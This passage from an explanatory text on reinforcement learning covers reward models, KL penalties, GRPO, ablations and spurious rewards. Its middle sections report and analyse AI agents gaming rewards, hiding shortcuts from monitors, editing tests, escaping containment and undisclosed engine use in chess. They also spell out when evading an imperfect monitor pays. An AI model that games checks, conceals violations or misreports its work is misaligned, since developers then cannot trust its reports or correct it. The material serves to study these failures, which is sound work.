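Silver and colleagues' claim about risk also needs a qualification, because it can depend on what the state records. Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses whether to add 0 or 1, and wants its total to vary as little as possible. The best policy is to choose the opposite of what it just received, so that the total is always 1. A policy that sees only the current choice can't do this, whatever Markov reward it is trained on. If the state also records the first result, a single-number reward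 is enough.

The theorem holds whether the reward represents the preferences of the agent, which then computes the reward from its own observations, or those of a designer, who supplies it from outside. A designer's preferences may concern things the agent never observes, in which case the agent can't compute the reward itself.

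## Language models trained on human ratings, automatic checks and penalties

Developers of language models mostly avoid writing formulas to score answers. A racing game comes with a score, but nobody has a formula that separates a good letter of condolence from a bad one, and a rough formula can lead to the kind of reward hacking that OpenAI saw in its boat race. Developers instead ask people to judge answers and train a network to imitate those judgements. For tasks such as mathematics and programming, they write a program that checks the result. They also subtract a penalty from the reward to discourage some kinds of behaviour.

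Before reinforcement learning, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text, so it can already write fluent answers. During reinforcement learning, each complete answer counts as one attempt, and the reward usually comes once, at the end.

### From comparisons to a reward

People are inconsistent when they give marks out of ten, and one rater's 7 may be another's 5. Developers therefore usually show a rater two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. To turn these choices into numbers, they use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

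P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. A lead of 1 makes it 73 per cent and a lead of 3 makes it 95 per cent.

The reward model, the network that outputs these scores, is usually a language model whose last layer produces a single number instead of a next token. Training adjusts it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. If it gives 2 to the answer the rater preferred and 1 to the other, it assigns that choice a probability of 0.73, and the update widens the gap between the scores with a strength of 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. If the scores were reversed, the choice would have a probability of 0.27 and the strength would be 0.73.

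This formula depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score changes no probability, so a score of 3 has meaning only relative to the score of another answer to the same prompt.

The formula also assumes that all answers lie on one scale. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no scores can reproduce those preferences, because they aren't transitive. And if 60 per cent of raters like short answers and 40 per cent like long ones, the reward model scores short answers slightly higher, without representing the two groups of raters separately.

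### Staying close to the reference model

Once the reward model exists, developers could train the language model to maximise its score and nothing else. They usually subtract a second term, which grows as the policy π moves away from a reference model π_ref, a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt and y is the answer. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the answers that the policy writes. It is 0 if π and π_ref give every answer the same probability. β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π_ref.

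This problem has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and reweights them:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model writes a short answer half the time and a long one half the time, and 60 per cent of raters prefer the short one. The Bradley–Terry formula then puts the short answer ahead by log(60/40), or about 0.41. With β = 1, the best policy writes the short answer 60 per cent of the time, which matches the split among the raters. With β = 0.1, the odds become (60/40)¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the policy writes the short answer 98 per cent of the time. A mild majority preference has turned into near-uniform behaviour, although the reward model represented the raters' choices perfectly.

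Developers keep the divergence term mainly because reward models are imperfect. A reward model learns from a limited set of answers, so its scores for very different answers are unreliable. Even for ordinary answers, its scores can reflect the raters' biases, such as a preference for length or flattery, and a policy trained on those scores then becomes long-winded or flattering. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect of optimising against an imperfect reward model. They used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its choices. As they optimised harder against a small model, its score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

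The divergence term limits how far this goes, but it protects much better against strange answers than against common ones. If a model always gives an answer that the reference model writes once in a million attempts, the penalty is 13.8β, which is β times the natural logarithm of a million. If the reference model writes the answer one time in ten, the penalty is only 2.3β. The term therefore strongly discourages gibberish that happens to score well, but it may discourage flattery only weakly.

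Rearranging the same solution for r gives β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues used this in 2023 to train a policy directly on the raters' choices, a method they called direct preference optimisation. It needs no separate reward model because the reward is computed from the ratio of the two models' probabilities.

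Usually, the developer picks the raters and writes their instructions, and the raters' choices shape the reward function. A separate network computes the reward from only the prompt and the answer. This network typically stays fixed while the policy trains, though developers may later collect comparisons of the policy's newest answers and retrain it. The divergence term, however, depends on the policy's own probabilities, so the same answer to the same prompt can have a different total reward after an update, even though no person or program has judged it again.

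### Automatic checks and GRPO

If a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can grade the model's final answer without a human rater, giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, the program can run a set of tests. Researchers call rewards from such checks verifiable rewards.

A common algorithm for training on them is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and later used for its reasoning model R1. GRPO has the model attempt the same problem several times and uses the group's average reward as the baseline, without the critic that PPO usually uses for this.

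Suppose the model makes four attempts and only the first is correct, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for the first attempt and 0.0625 for each of the others, which average 0.1875, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, about 0.433. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

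- for the correct attempt, (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ 1.73;
- for each failed attempt, (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58.

The algorithm then assigns each attempt's advantage to every token in it, which makes the tokens of the correct attempt more likely and those of the failed ones less likely. Like PPO, it limits each update, typically by ignoring any further gain once a token's probability has risen by about 20 per cent. The original version also subtracts a β-weighted penalty for diverging from a reference model.

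If a fraction p of the attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each failure has −√(p/(1 − p)). A single success in eight attempts therefore has an advantage of 2.65, while each success in a group with three out of four correct has only 0.58. If all attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem. The boat that never reached the finish line had the same difficulty, but it is usually less severe for a language model, which can already solve some of the problems some of the time when training starts.

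Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the reward. Rewards of 100, 0, 0 and 0 would give the same advantages as before, as would 1, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.99. This is harmless if the reward is a reliable check, but with a noisy reward model it can turn a meaningless difference of 0.01 into a full-sized update.

An engineer chooses the check, a program outside the learner runs it, and the learning algorithm does not adjust it. But the check typically uses very little information. If it looks only at the final answer, an attempt that reaches the right number through two errors that cancel gets +1.73 on every token, while an attempt with nine correct steps and a mistake at the end gets −0.58 on every token. A coding agent may also be able to edit its tests. It can then change the reward without changing the engineer's rule, like the robot arm that could reach the wire of the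 battery gauge.

### Penalties that depend on detection

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio described recent incidents in which AI agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and tried to avoid detection. In one, an AI model carried out an unauthorised cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that such behaviour follows from how developers train agents. In the analysis, an agent gets a positive reward for accomplishing its mission and a negative one when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. Training favours violating the rules if doing so brings more expected reward than respecting them, even after penalties.

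The comparison is short enough to write out. Let success pay R, and let the agent succeed with probability p₁ if it follows the rule and p₂ if it breaks it. The monitor detects a breach with probability q and then subtracts a penalty C. Following the rule is worth p₁R and breaking it is worth p₂R − qC, so breaking it pays more whenever

q < (p₂ − p₁) R / C

Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of 3 if a monitor detects it breaking a rule. It succeeds half the time when it follows the rule and every time when it breaks the rule. If the monitor detects a breach with probability q, the expected reward is 0.5 for following the rule and 1 − 3q for breaking it. Breaking the rule has a higher expected reward when q is less than 1/6.

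A monitor whose average detection rate exceeds this threshold may still be too weak. Suppose the agent can break the rule crudely, which the monitor detects 80 per cent of the time, or discreetly, which it detects 5 per cent of the time. If the breaches are split evenly between the two kinds, the monitor detects 42.5 per cent of them, well above the threshold. But a crude breach is worth 1 − 2.4 = −1.4 and a discreet one is worth 1 − 0.15 = 0.85, compared with 0.5 for following the rule, so training will suppress crude breaches and encourage discreet ones. Baum likewise concludes that more training can make an agent less safe by improving its ability to evade the monitor.

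The agent doesn't have to plan any of this. Suppose GRPO compares four attempts: one that followed the rule and succeeded, one that followed it and failed, one that broke the rule undetected, and one that broke it and was caught. Their rewards are 1, 0, 1 and −2. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is about 1.22, so the advantages are about 0.82, 0, 0.82 and −1.63. GRPO therefore reinforces the undetected violation as strongly as the success that followed the rule.

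Raising the penalty to 30 would lower the threshold from 1 in 6 to 1 in 60, but it would also make false alarms more harmful. If monitors wrongly penalise 2 per cent of honest attempts, the expected reward for an honest attempt is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and the agent does better by not attempting the task. The adjustable penalty weight from constrained reinforcement learning doesn't solve the problem of hidden violations either, because they don't raise the weight.

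According to Baum, reward optimisation can lead an agent to treat a safety instruction as an obstacle between it and the reward, rather than as evidence of what its developers want. Separate training in good behaviour may not fix this, because an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart may learn to follow the rules only when it is being trained in good behaviour. A better monitor helps, but Baum thinks it leads to a cat-and-mouse game in which even one loss for people may be unacceptable.

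Byrnes (2025) argues in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* that a negative reward for lying looks the same as a negative reward for getting caught lying. An engineer may intend to penalize lying, but the program can only subtract reward when it detects a lie. Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world. Game scores, automatic checks and reward models are all behaviorist in this sense.

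Byrnes therefore predicts that sufficiently capable agents will come to want to break rules whenever they can get away with it. Byrnes argues that honeypots, staged opportunities to misbehave that developers secretly watch, would not prevent this, and compares the agent to a prisoner whom guards have caught and punished after several escape attempts. If a riot later leaves the gate open and the guards dead, the prisoner will still leave, because the punishments taught him which attempts fail but did not remove his wish to be free. Developers might also hope that "follow the rules" is simpler to learn than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice". Byrnes answers that reinforcement learning handles exceptions well. For example, a program can learn to avoid the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue.

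The claim that the two reward functions are identical is hard to dispute. The prediction about what agents will want is much less certain, because a reward function does not determine how a model behaves in situations outside its training, and trained models may not pursue reward at all. The prisoner also wanted to escape before anyone punished him, whereas a model might be reliably penalized before it forms any such habit. Byrnes grants that the argument is not airtight. It mainly concerns future systems that get most of their competence from reinforcement learning, and Byrnes thinks reinforcement learning from human ratings is too weak to produce such schemes. Byrnes worries more about training on verifiable rewards, since models trained that way have often lied and cheated.

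If a program can reliably check for violations, a simple penalty can work. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* tests this with tasks that a model can complete either within its permissions or by overstepping them. With *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) as the source, the effect of the reward is easy to see in the share of attempts that completed the task safely under restricted permissions:

| Training | Safe completions |
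|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 72.9% |
| Reward for the task only | 25.0% |
| Reward for the task, minus a penalty for violations | 91.7% |

The model trained with the penalty also completed more authorised work than the starting model. When the researchers widened its permissions, it used the extra resources, so it had not simply learned to avoid them. These results fit the detection formula. When q is close to 1, breaking the rule in the worked example is worth about −2, which is clearly worse than following it.

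### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text to check whether a model took a shortcut. They might naturally also penalise the model whenever its reasoning mentions one. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was unintentionally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

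According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the frequency of words related to hacking, which Google used to measure open discussion of shortcuts, fell by 61 per cent over the course of training. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent, and solution features that Google associates with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common.

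If those features track the number of shortcuts, then unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1), while shortcuts that the model mentioned at all fell by only about a tenth. A developer who judged the run by the words the model used would have thought the problem was shrinking.

The run was small and not part of any production model. Google also did a similar run in which the reasoning was hidden from whatever assigned the penalty. Talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in the first one. It is less clear that the penalty caused the 26 per cent rise, since a reward for passing checks can encourage shortcuts by itself. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

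A reward that uses the model's reasoning as well as its answer draws on more information than one that uses only the answer, but it is still open to Byrnes's objection, because training can change the written reasoning as easily as it changes the answer. The model can avoid a penalty on admitted shortcuts either by not taking them or by not admitting them, and it may lose no task reward by leaving out the admission. Baum adds that reward optimisation can favour motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning that arrives at a convenient conclusion, even if the reward does not depend directly on the reasoning.

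### Cheating or unclear instructions

Some apparent reward hacking may have a more innocent explanation. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) repeats an experiment in which OpenAI's model Astra plays chess against a strong program. According to the prompt, the test would measure "your ability to play chess" and only a win would score. Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human player, was available on the same computer. Astra used it in all 20 games, won 19 and drew one, and never disclosed in its final report that it had used the engine.

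Hoang doubted that this was clearly cheating. OpenAI trains Astra to use tools, so "your ability" might reasonably include them. So Hoang linked the phrase to a short file that defined a person's or model's own ability as what it can do through its own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The file did not mention engines. Astra read it at the start of each of five games, never used the engine, and lost all five.

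Hoang then looked for the smallest change with the same effect, testing 41 versions of the prompt three times each and the five most promising ten more times.

| Wording | Games in which Astra used the engine |
|---|---|
| "Your ability", undefined | 20 of 20 |
| "Your own ability", with the full definition | 0 of 5 |
| "Your own reasoning" in the prompt, no file | 1 of 10 |
| File: "Own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
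| File: "Your own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| File: "Your own ability means reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| File: "Your own knowledge." | 3 of 10 |

These are small samples from one model and one task. The drop from 20 of 20 to 0 of 5 is too large to put down to chance, but five games are too few to estimate how often Astra would still use the engine. Even if it used the engine in 45 per cent of games, about one in twenty sets of five games would contain no engine use. Hoang calls the experiment small and accepts that a test of chess ability reasonably implies choosing one's own moves. The more limited conclusion is that failing to infer an unstated rule differs from knowingly breaking a stated one, and that the original prompt gave no way to tell them apart.

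A larger study, *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), found a similar effect. Seven models faced a test that contradicted the specification they were supposed to follow. Five cheated, in 88 per cent of their attempts overall. After the researchers added one sentence stating which had priority, no model cheated in 280 attempts, and in 279 of them the model left the contradictory test failing and reported the conflict. Putting the models under more pressure made no difference once the priority was clear.

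Their earlier reasoning is harder to explain as a simple misunderstanding, because the models had noticed the prohibition and found reasons why it did not apply. Some called the tests "the source of truth", while others treated the prohibition as a rule for "the normal case". They may have been honestly trying to resolve a conflict, or this may be the motivated reasoning that Baum expects from reward optimisation. That one sentence stopped it does not show which explanation is right.

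In a reply to Hoang, Brendan Long objects that a user can't try 41 wordings to find the one that works. For the model to be safe in practice, the user has to know beforehand that it will do what they meant. Clear wording also doesn't guarantee that a model will comply after training that rewards only the result. The models in *Shortcuts and Boundaries* received the applicable requirements, but training on the task reward still reinforced violating them.

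## From Atari to reasoning models: which parts of the algorithm drive progress

A reward affects behaviour only through the learning algorithm that uses it. Over the past decade, researchers have changed that algorithm many times while keeping the reward the same, and scores have risen greatly. To find out which changes raised the scores, they run ablations, in which they remove or replace one component, retrain the system from scratch and compare the results.

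Ablations are easy to misread because two components can do the same job. Suppose an agent scores 50 with neither component A nor component B, 70 with either one, and 72 with both. Adding A to the bare agent raises the score by 20 points, so A looks vital, but removing A from the full agent lowers it by only 2, so A looks almost useless. Both measurements are correct, and real agents show the same pattern.

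### Six improvements to one Atari player

DeepMind's deep Q-network, or DQN, learned to play Atari games from raw screen images. It uses the Q-learning rule with a neural network in place of the table of estimates Q(s, a). DQN keeps its last million steps in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from them. An older copy of the network supplies the estimates for the next state, which keeps learning fairly stable.

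DQN's reward is the change in the game's score, clipped to between −1 and +1. A target worth 10 points and a target worth 100 therefore both give +1, and the agent may learn to prefer two small targets to one large one. So the games' makers and DQN's engineers both helped choose the reward. Rainbow, a later agent built on DQN, kept the same clipping.

*Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined six published improvements to DQN, then removed them one at a time. Agents were scored on 57 Atari games, with 0 per cent set at random play and 100 per cent at a human expert's average score. The combined agent's median score was 223 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for DQN and 164 per cent for the best of the other agents. It matched DQN's final performance after 7 million of the 200 million frames in a full run.

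| Component | What it does | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised replay | Replays steps with large prediction errors more often | Large drop |
| Multi-step learning | Adds up three actual rewards before relying on an estimate | Large drop |
| Distributional learning | Predicts the spread of possible returns as well as the average | Drop, but only after 40 million frames |
| Noisy networks | Explores by means of learned noise in the network | Drop overall, small gains on some games |
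| Duelling network | Estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action | Little change in the median |
| Double Q-learning | Picks the best next action with one network and evaluates it with another | Little change in the median |

Double Q-learning corrects an upward bias in the original rule, which takes the maximum of several noisy estimates. For example, if two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, the larger estimate averages 0.5. In published results, adding double Q-learning to DQN, a simple agent, raised the median score from 79 to 117 per cent.

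Double Q-learning, which reduces overestimation, made little difference in Rainbow. Hessel and colleagues suspect that another component was already holding the estimates down. Rainbow's distributional component can't represent a return above 10, and they found that actual returns were often higher than that. The agent was therefore underestimating its returns and had little overestimation to correct.

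The ranking in the table therefore applies to this agent on these games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites Obando-Ceron and Castro (2021), who argued that smaller benchmarks can reveal different interactions between the components. Smaller benchmarks also make such studies practical, since one Rainbow run took about ten days on a graphics processor.

### The fine print of PPO

PPO seemed to succeed because of one idea, a way to limit each update with little computation. Its predecessor, TRPO, enforces an explicit limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies, which takes a lot of computation. PPO instead uses the clipping that GRPO later adopted.

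*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) identifies nine other changes in the standard PPO code that the original paper barely described, if at all. Some are mundane, such as different initial weights, a learning rate that shrinks during training, and rescaled observations. But two alter the reward. The code divides rewards by a running measure of how much they vary and cuts off extreme values, so two teams that think they are training on the same reward may be using different ones.

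To separate the effect of these extras from that of the main idea, the researchers trained both algorithms with and without the extras on three simulated robots. They trained at least 80 agents for each average reward in the table.

| Algorithm | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with extras | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO without extras | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| TRPO with extras | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
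| TRPO without extras | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |
| PPO with extras but no clipping | 2867 | 2371 | 831 |

On each robot, the largest gain from adding the extras was about two to four times the largest difference between PPO and TRPO. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the core algorithm doesn't seem to have a significant effect once the extras are held fixed. That conclusion is too strong for the humanoid, where TRPO with extras beat PPO by 224 points, well outside the margins of error. Still, most of PPO's apparent lead over TRPO came from the extras.

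The clip also limits policy changes less strictly than its description suggests. At the start of an update, the new policy is identical to the old one, so the clip has no effect yet, and a single large step can move the policy past the limit. In the experiments, PPO regularly exceeded the limit.

*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues, 2020), a much larger study, found more support for PPO's main idea. It trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots and varied over 50 design choices. Related choices were varied together, at random, because a good setting can perform badly when combined with an unsuitable one. PPO's clipped objective did better than the alternatives on four robots and was among the best on the fifth. Two methods with no mechanism for keeping the policy close to the previous one did worse on all five.

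These alternatives did not include TRPO, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Perhaps an algorithm needs some way to keep its updates small, and it matters less which one. When Engstrom and colleagues tuned PPO without clipping, they arrived at learning rates five to eight times lower than for ordinary PPO on the walker and the humanoid. The lower rates may have limited the size of the updates in place of clipping.

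Andrychowicz and colleagues also found large effects from details that researchers rarely study. Starting training with smaller weights in the last layer of the policy network was enough to raise performance on the humanoid by 66 per cent. Rescaling the observations was crucial on four of the five robots. Clipping the value estimates, a standard addition to PPO, made performance worse.

### A learning rule that nobody wrote

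People worked out the formulas for DQN, PPO and their relatives by hand. In "Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms" (*Nature*, 2025), Oh, Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the formula with a neural network and trained that network too. They call the resulting rule DiscoRL in *disco rl*, their summary of the work.

An agent trained with DiscoRL outputs a policy and a set of predictions, some of which have no meaning assigned in advance. A second network, the meta-network, uses the agent's actions, rewards and predictions to produce targets, which are the action probabilities and predictions that the agent should have output. The agent then updates its own network to bring its outputs closer to these targets. The meta-network starts out random, so its targets are useless at first. To improve it, the researchers run a large population of agents, each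 in its own environment, and measure how much reward they collect after following the targets. They then calculate how to adjust the meta-network so that the agents would have collected more.

The reward therefore serves both as an input to the rule and as the measure of whether the rule works. DiscoRL learns how to use the reward, but it doesn't generate the reward or change how the game computes it.

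*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, 2020) describes an earlier rule that was learned only from toy environments but still transferred reasonably well to Atari games. The 2025 team scaled this up. They trained one rule, Disco57, on the 57 Atari games and tested it on two unfamiliar collections, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added those collections to the training set to produce Disco103, and tested both rules on three more games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban.

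Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL beat or roughly matched the best existing algorithms on several of these benchmarks, and that training on more varied and complex environments made the rule stronger. The predictions without assigned meanings carried information about upcoming large rewards and about how random the agent's policy would be, although nobody had designed the rule to track either.

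Disco103 took 60 hours to produce on 2,048 specialised processor cores, according to *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026). Gaspard, an independent researcher, compared it with DQN on six small tasks, with 4 million steps per agent. Disco103 scored higher on two, the Atari games Qbert (874 against 409) and Seaquest (441 against 389), and lower on the other four, including a lunar landing task (94 against 188). The Seaquest lead could easily be chance, since there were only five agents per method and their scores varied widely. The setting was also unusual for Disco103, because the agents were small networks that read the console's memory, whereas DeepMind's agents learned from screen images.

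Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, found that Disco103's apparent advantage over DQN in adapting to a change came from a difference in their replay buffers. Luo reversed the effect of the actions partway through training in a simple game called Catch. Disco103 scored 0.516 higher than DQN on a measure of performance after the switch, but DQN's replay buffer still held many steps from before it. With buffers of the same size, DQN led by 0.090, and clearing the buffer at the switch widened its lead to 0.315.

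Luo also multiplied the rewards in Catch by a positive constant. This leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can ruin learning if the algorithm is designed for rewards of a certain size. Disco103 handled factors from 0.001 to 1,000, mainly because of an internal memory that builds up during training. When Luo kept resetting that memory to zero, Disco103 handled only factors from 1 to 1,000.

Gaspard's main experiment trained a new learning rule on sixteen games made of random neural networks. Half of the reward in each game came from matching an arbitrary strategy and half from an arbitrary score for the next state. On all six human-designed tasks, the trained rule did better than its untrained version but worse than DQN. So training on meaningless rewards can improve a learning rule, although these rewards were consistent and an agent could discover what earned them.

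### The ceiling and the climb

Ablations are far more expensive for language models. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) on theirs. Most experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with an automatic check as the reward. The researchers tracked its pass rate on 1,000 problems they had held back, and fitted a curve to the results:

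R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the pass rate rises.

Suppose two training recipes both start at 0.35 with B = 2. One has a ceiling of 0.55 and gets halfway there after 1,000 GPU-hours, while the other has a ceiling of 0.61 but takes 3,000 GPU-hours to get halfway. The first recipe leads by 0.45 to 0.38 after 1,000 hours but trails by 0.55 to 0.59 after 10,000. A laboratory that can only run the short experiment would pick the wrong recipe unless it fits the curves and compares their ceilings.

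The researchers started from an algorithm similar to GRPO and changed one thing at a time. Several changes raised the ceiling:

- a different objective called CISPO, which limits the weight of a token but keeps learning from it, whereas the usual clip can make the algorithm ignore it;
- more precise arithmetic in the last layer, which raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61;
- more problems in each update;
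- longer answers, which slowed progress at first;
- a larger model, which overtook the smaller one's performance with a sixth of its reinforcement learning compute.

The gain from arithmetic comes from reducing rounding errors, not from reinforcement learning theory. Developers generate answers with one program and update the model with another, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Training compares those probabilities, so small rounding errors can distort the updates.

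Other choices mostly affected how quickly performance improved. Generating new answers without waiting for each update to finish made training much faster but hardly changed the performance ceiling. Dividing advantages by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, made little difference, much as Andrychowicz and colleagues had found for simulated robots. The paper lists skipping problems that the model nearly always solves among the choices that mainly affect speed, but in its own test this filter also raised the ceiling.

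Khatri and colleagues combined the best settings into a recipe called ScaleRL, then undid one choice at a time in runs of up to 16,000 GPU-hours. This time most of the ceilings stayed about the same. Going back to the older objective mainly reduced the steepness, from 2.01 to 1.77, and even the arithmetic fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. As with double Q-learning in Rainbow, a change that greatly improved a weak recipe added little to a strong one. They still recommend keeping all the components because some prevent problems in other settings. The arithmetic fix, for instance, did help a larger model.

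In a single run of 100,000 GPU-hours, the curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half. Such predictions are useful for planning, but they were tested only up to twice the compute used to fit the curve, or just under three times for a larger model.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) questions how relevant the ceiling is to ordinary training runs. The curve typically flattens only at more computing power than most developers can afford. Before that point, a curve with no ceiling, in which the pass rate rises in proportion to the logarithm of computing power, fits about as well. Both curves predicted results reliably in mathematics up to twice the computing power, but less reliably in coding and planning.

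The formula shows why the ceiling, A, is hard to estimate before the pass rate levels off. Near the middle of the curve, the pass rate rises by about (A − R₀)B/4 each time computing power grows by a factor of 2.7. A total gain (A − R₀) of 0.2 with B = 2 and a total gain of 0.4 with B = 1 both give a rise of 0.1, so researchers can't tell them apart using only data from that part of the curve.

### What if the reward is a coin toss?

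All of these studies assume that the reward carries useful information. In "Spurious Rewards" (2025), Shao and colleagues tested that assumption by training language models with rewards that were random, based only on the format of the answer, or deliberately wrong. Random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, by 21.4 percentage points on the MATH-500 benchmark. This was almost three quarters of the 29.1-point gain from correct rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) summarises the results and the argument that followed.

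Llama and OLMo2, by contrast, improved little or got worse. Even Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems.

Without clipping, random rewards shouldn't improve a model on average, because the high and low rewards cancel out. But clipping affects common and rare tokens differently. If the limit is a 20 per cent change, a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the upper limit at 0.012. A token with a probability of 0.9 never reaches its upper limit of 1.08, because a probability can't exceed 1. Both tokens can reach the lower limit. The result is a slight push towards whatever the model already tended to write, an effect known as sharpening.

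Sharpening helps if the method a model uses most often is also its most accurate. Suppose a model attempts 60 per cent of problems by writing code, with 70 per cent accuracy, and the rest in prose, with 40 per cent accuracy. If training makes it use code every time, its overall accuracy rises from 58 to 70 per cent, even though the reward contained no information about which answers were correct. If the two accuracies were swapped, the same training would lower overall accuracy from 52 to 40 per cent. Shao and colleagues gave an explanation of this kind, in which clipping amplified Qwen's existing tendency to reason in code.

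Another explanation is that the model had seen the test problems during training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 per cent of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60 per cent of each, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark that the model could not have memorised, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving memorised answers.

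A third group of researchers argues that the training signal from clipping is too small to teach the model anything, and that the gains depend on how strong the model already is. They also found gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is. It also reports that Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to prompt wording. Omitting the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box can shift the starting score considerably, which may explain some of the differences between studies.

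An experiment that varied the input reinforces the point about starting models. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens, either alone or with an instruction to solve a maths problem. The results of the two conditions differed sharply, even though neither the strings nor the rewards contained any mathematics. In another test, one starting model changed more than another after training on the same attempts with the same random rewards.

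The dispute isn't settled, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. The memorisation figures are the strongest evidence so far, but memorisation can't easily explain gains in models that hadn't memorised the test. In any case, a rising score does not by itself show that a model learned from the content of its reward. Researchers need a random reward as a control, including when agents are rewarded by their own predictions. Compared with a random reward, the content of the reward accounted for only 7.7 points of Qwen's 29.1-point gain on MATH-500.

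That small share comes from one model on one benchmark, and the model could already partly do the task. A reward's content matters much more when the reward has to change what a model tends to do, as the penalty for violations did in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*.

### A few paragraphs on the reward

Byrnes complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. Yet the reward is a tiny piece of code with an enormous influence. DeepMind's board game program AlphaZero becomes superhuman at winning if it gets +1 for winning and −1 for losing, but it would become superhuman at losing if the signs were swapped.

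The textbooks can reasonably be defended, because methods of maximising reward carry over from one problem to another, while each game needs its own reward. Rainbow, for example, played 57 games with identical settings. Many papers also study reward shaping, cost limits and human ratings, even if textbooks don't devote chapters to them. Byrnes counts shaping and curiosity among the useful ideas, but thinks the field needs many more.

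Still, ablations can't show that the reward matters little, because they hold it fixed. Rainbow's 223 per cent measures game score, and the boat in CoastRunners also got an excellent score, by circling a lagoon and hitting targets instead of finishing the race. A better algorithm would probably have found that strategy sooner.

DiscoRL suggests that machines may eventually write most of the textbook's 300 pages. They can also help with the few paragraphs on reward, since programs can already search for good reward functions, but the search needs a way to measure which one is best. DiscoRL's own search relied on the rewards that came with its games, which are enough for an agent that plays Atari. Byrnes is worried about powerful agents that act among people. Nobody yet knows what to measure for those agents, so an automated search would find the reward function that does best on a faulty measure.

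## Simulated foragers and the search for a good reward function

Singh and colleagues compared the reward functions in their computer search using fitness, a measure borrowed from evolution. An animal's fitness is roughly its lifetime reproductive success. In their simulations, an agent's fitness is the number of times it eats. The agent learns from a reward after each step, while the experimenters add up its fitness over its lifetime.

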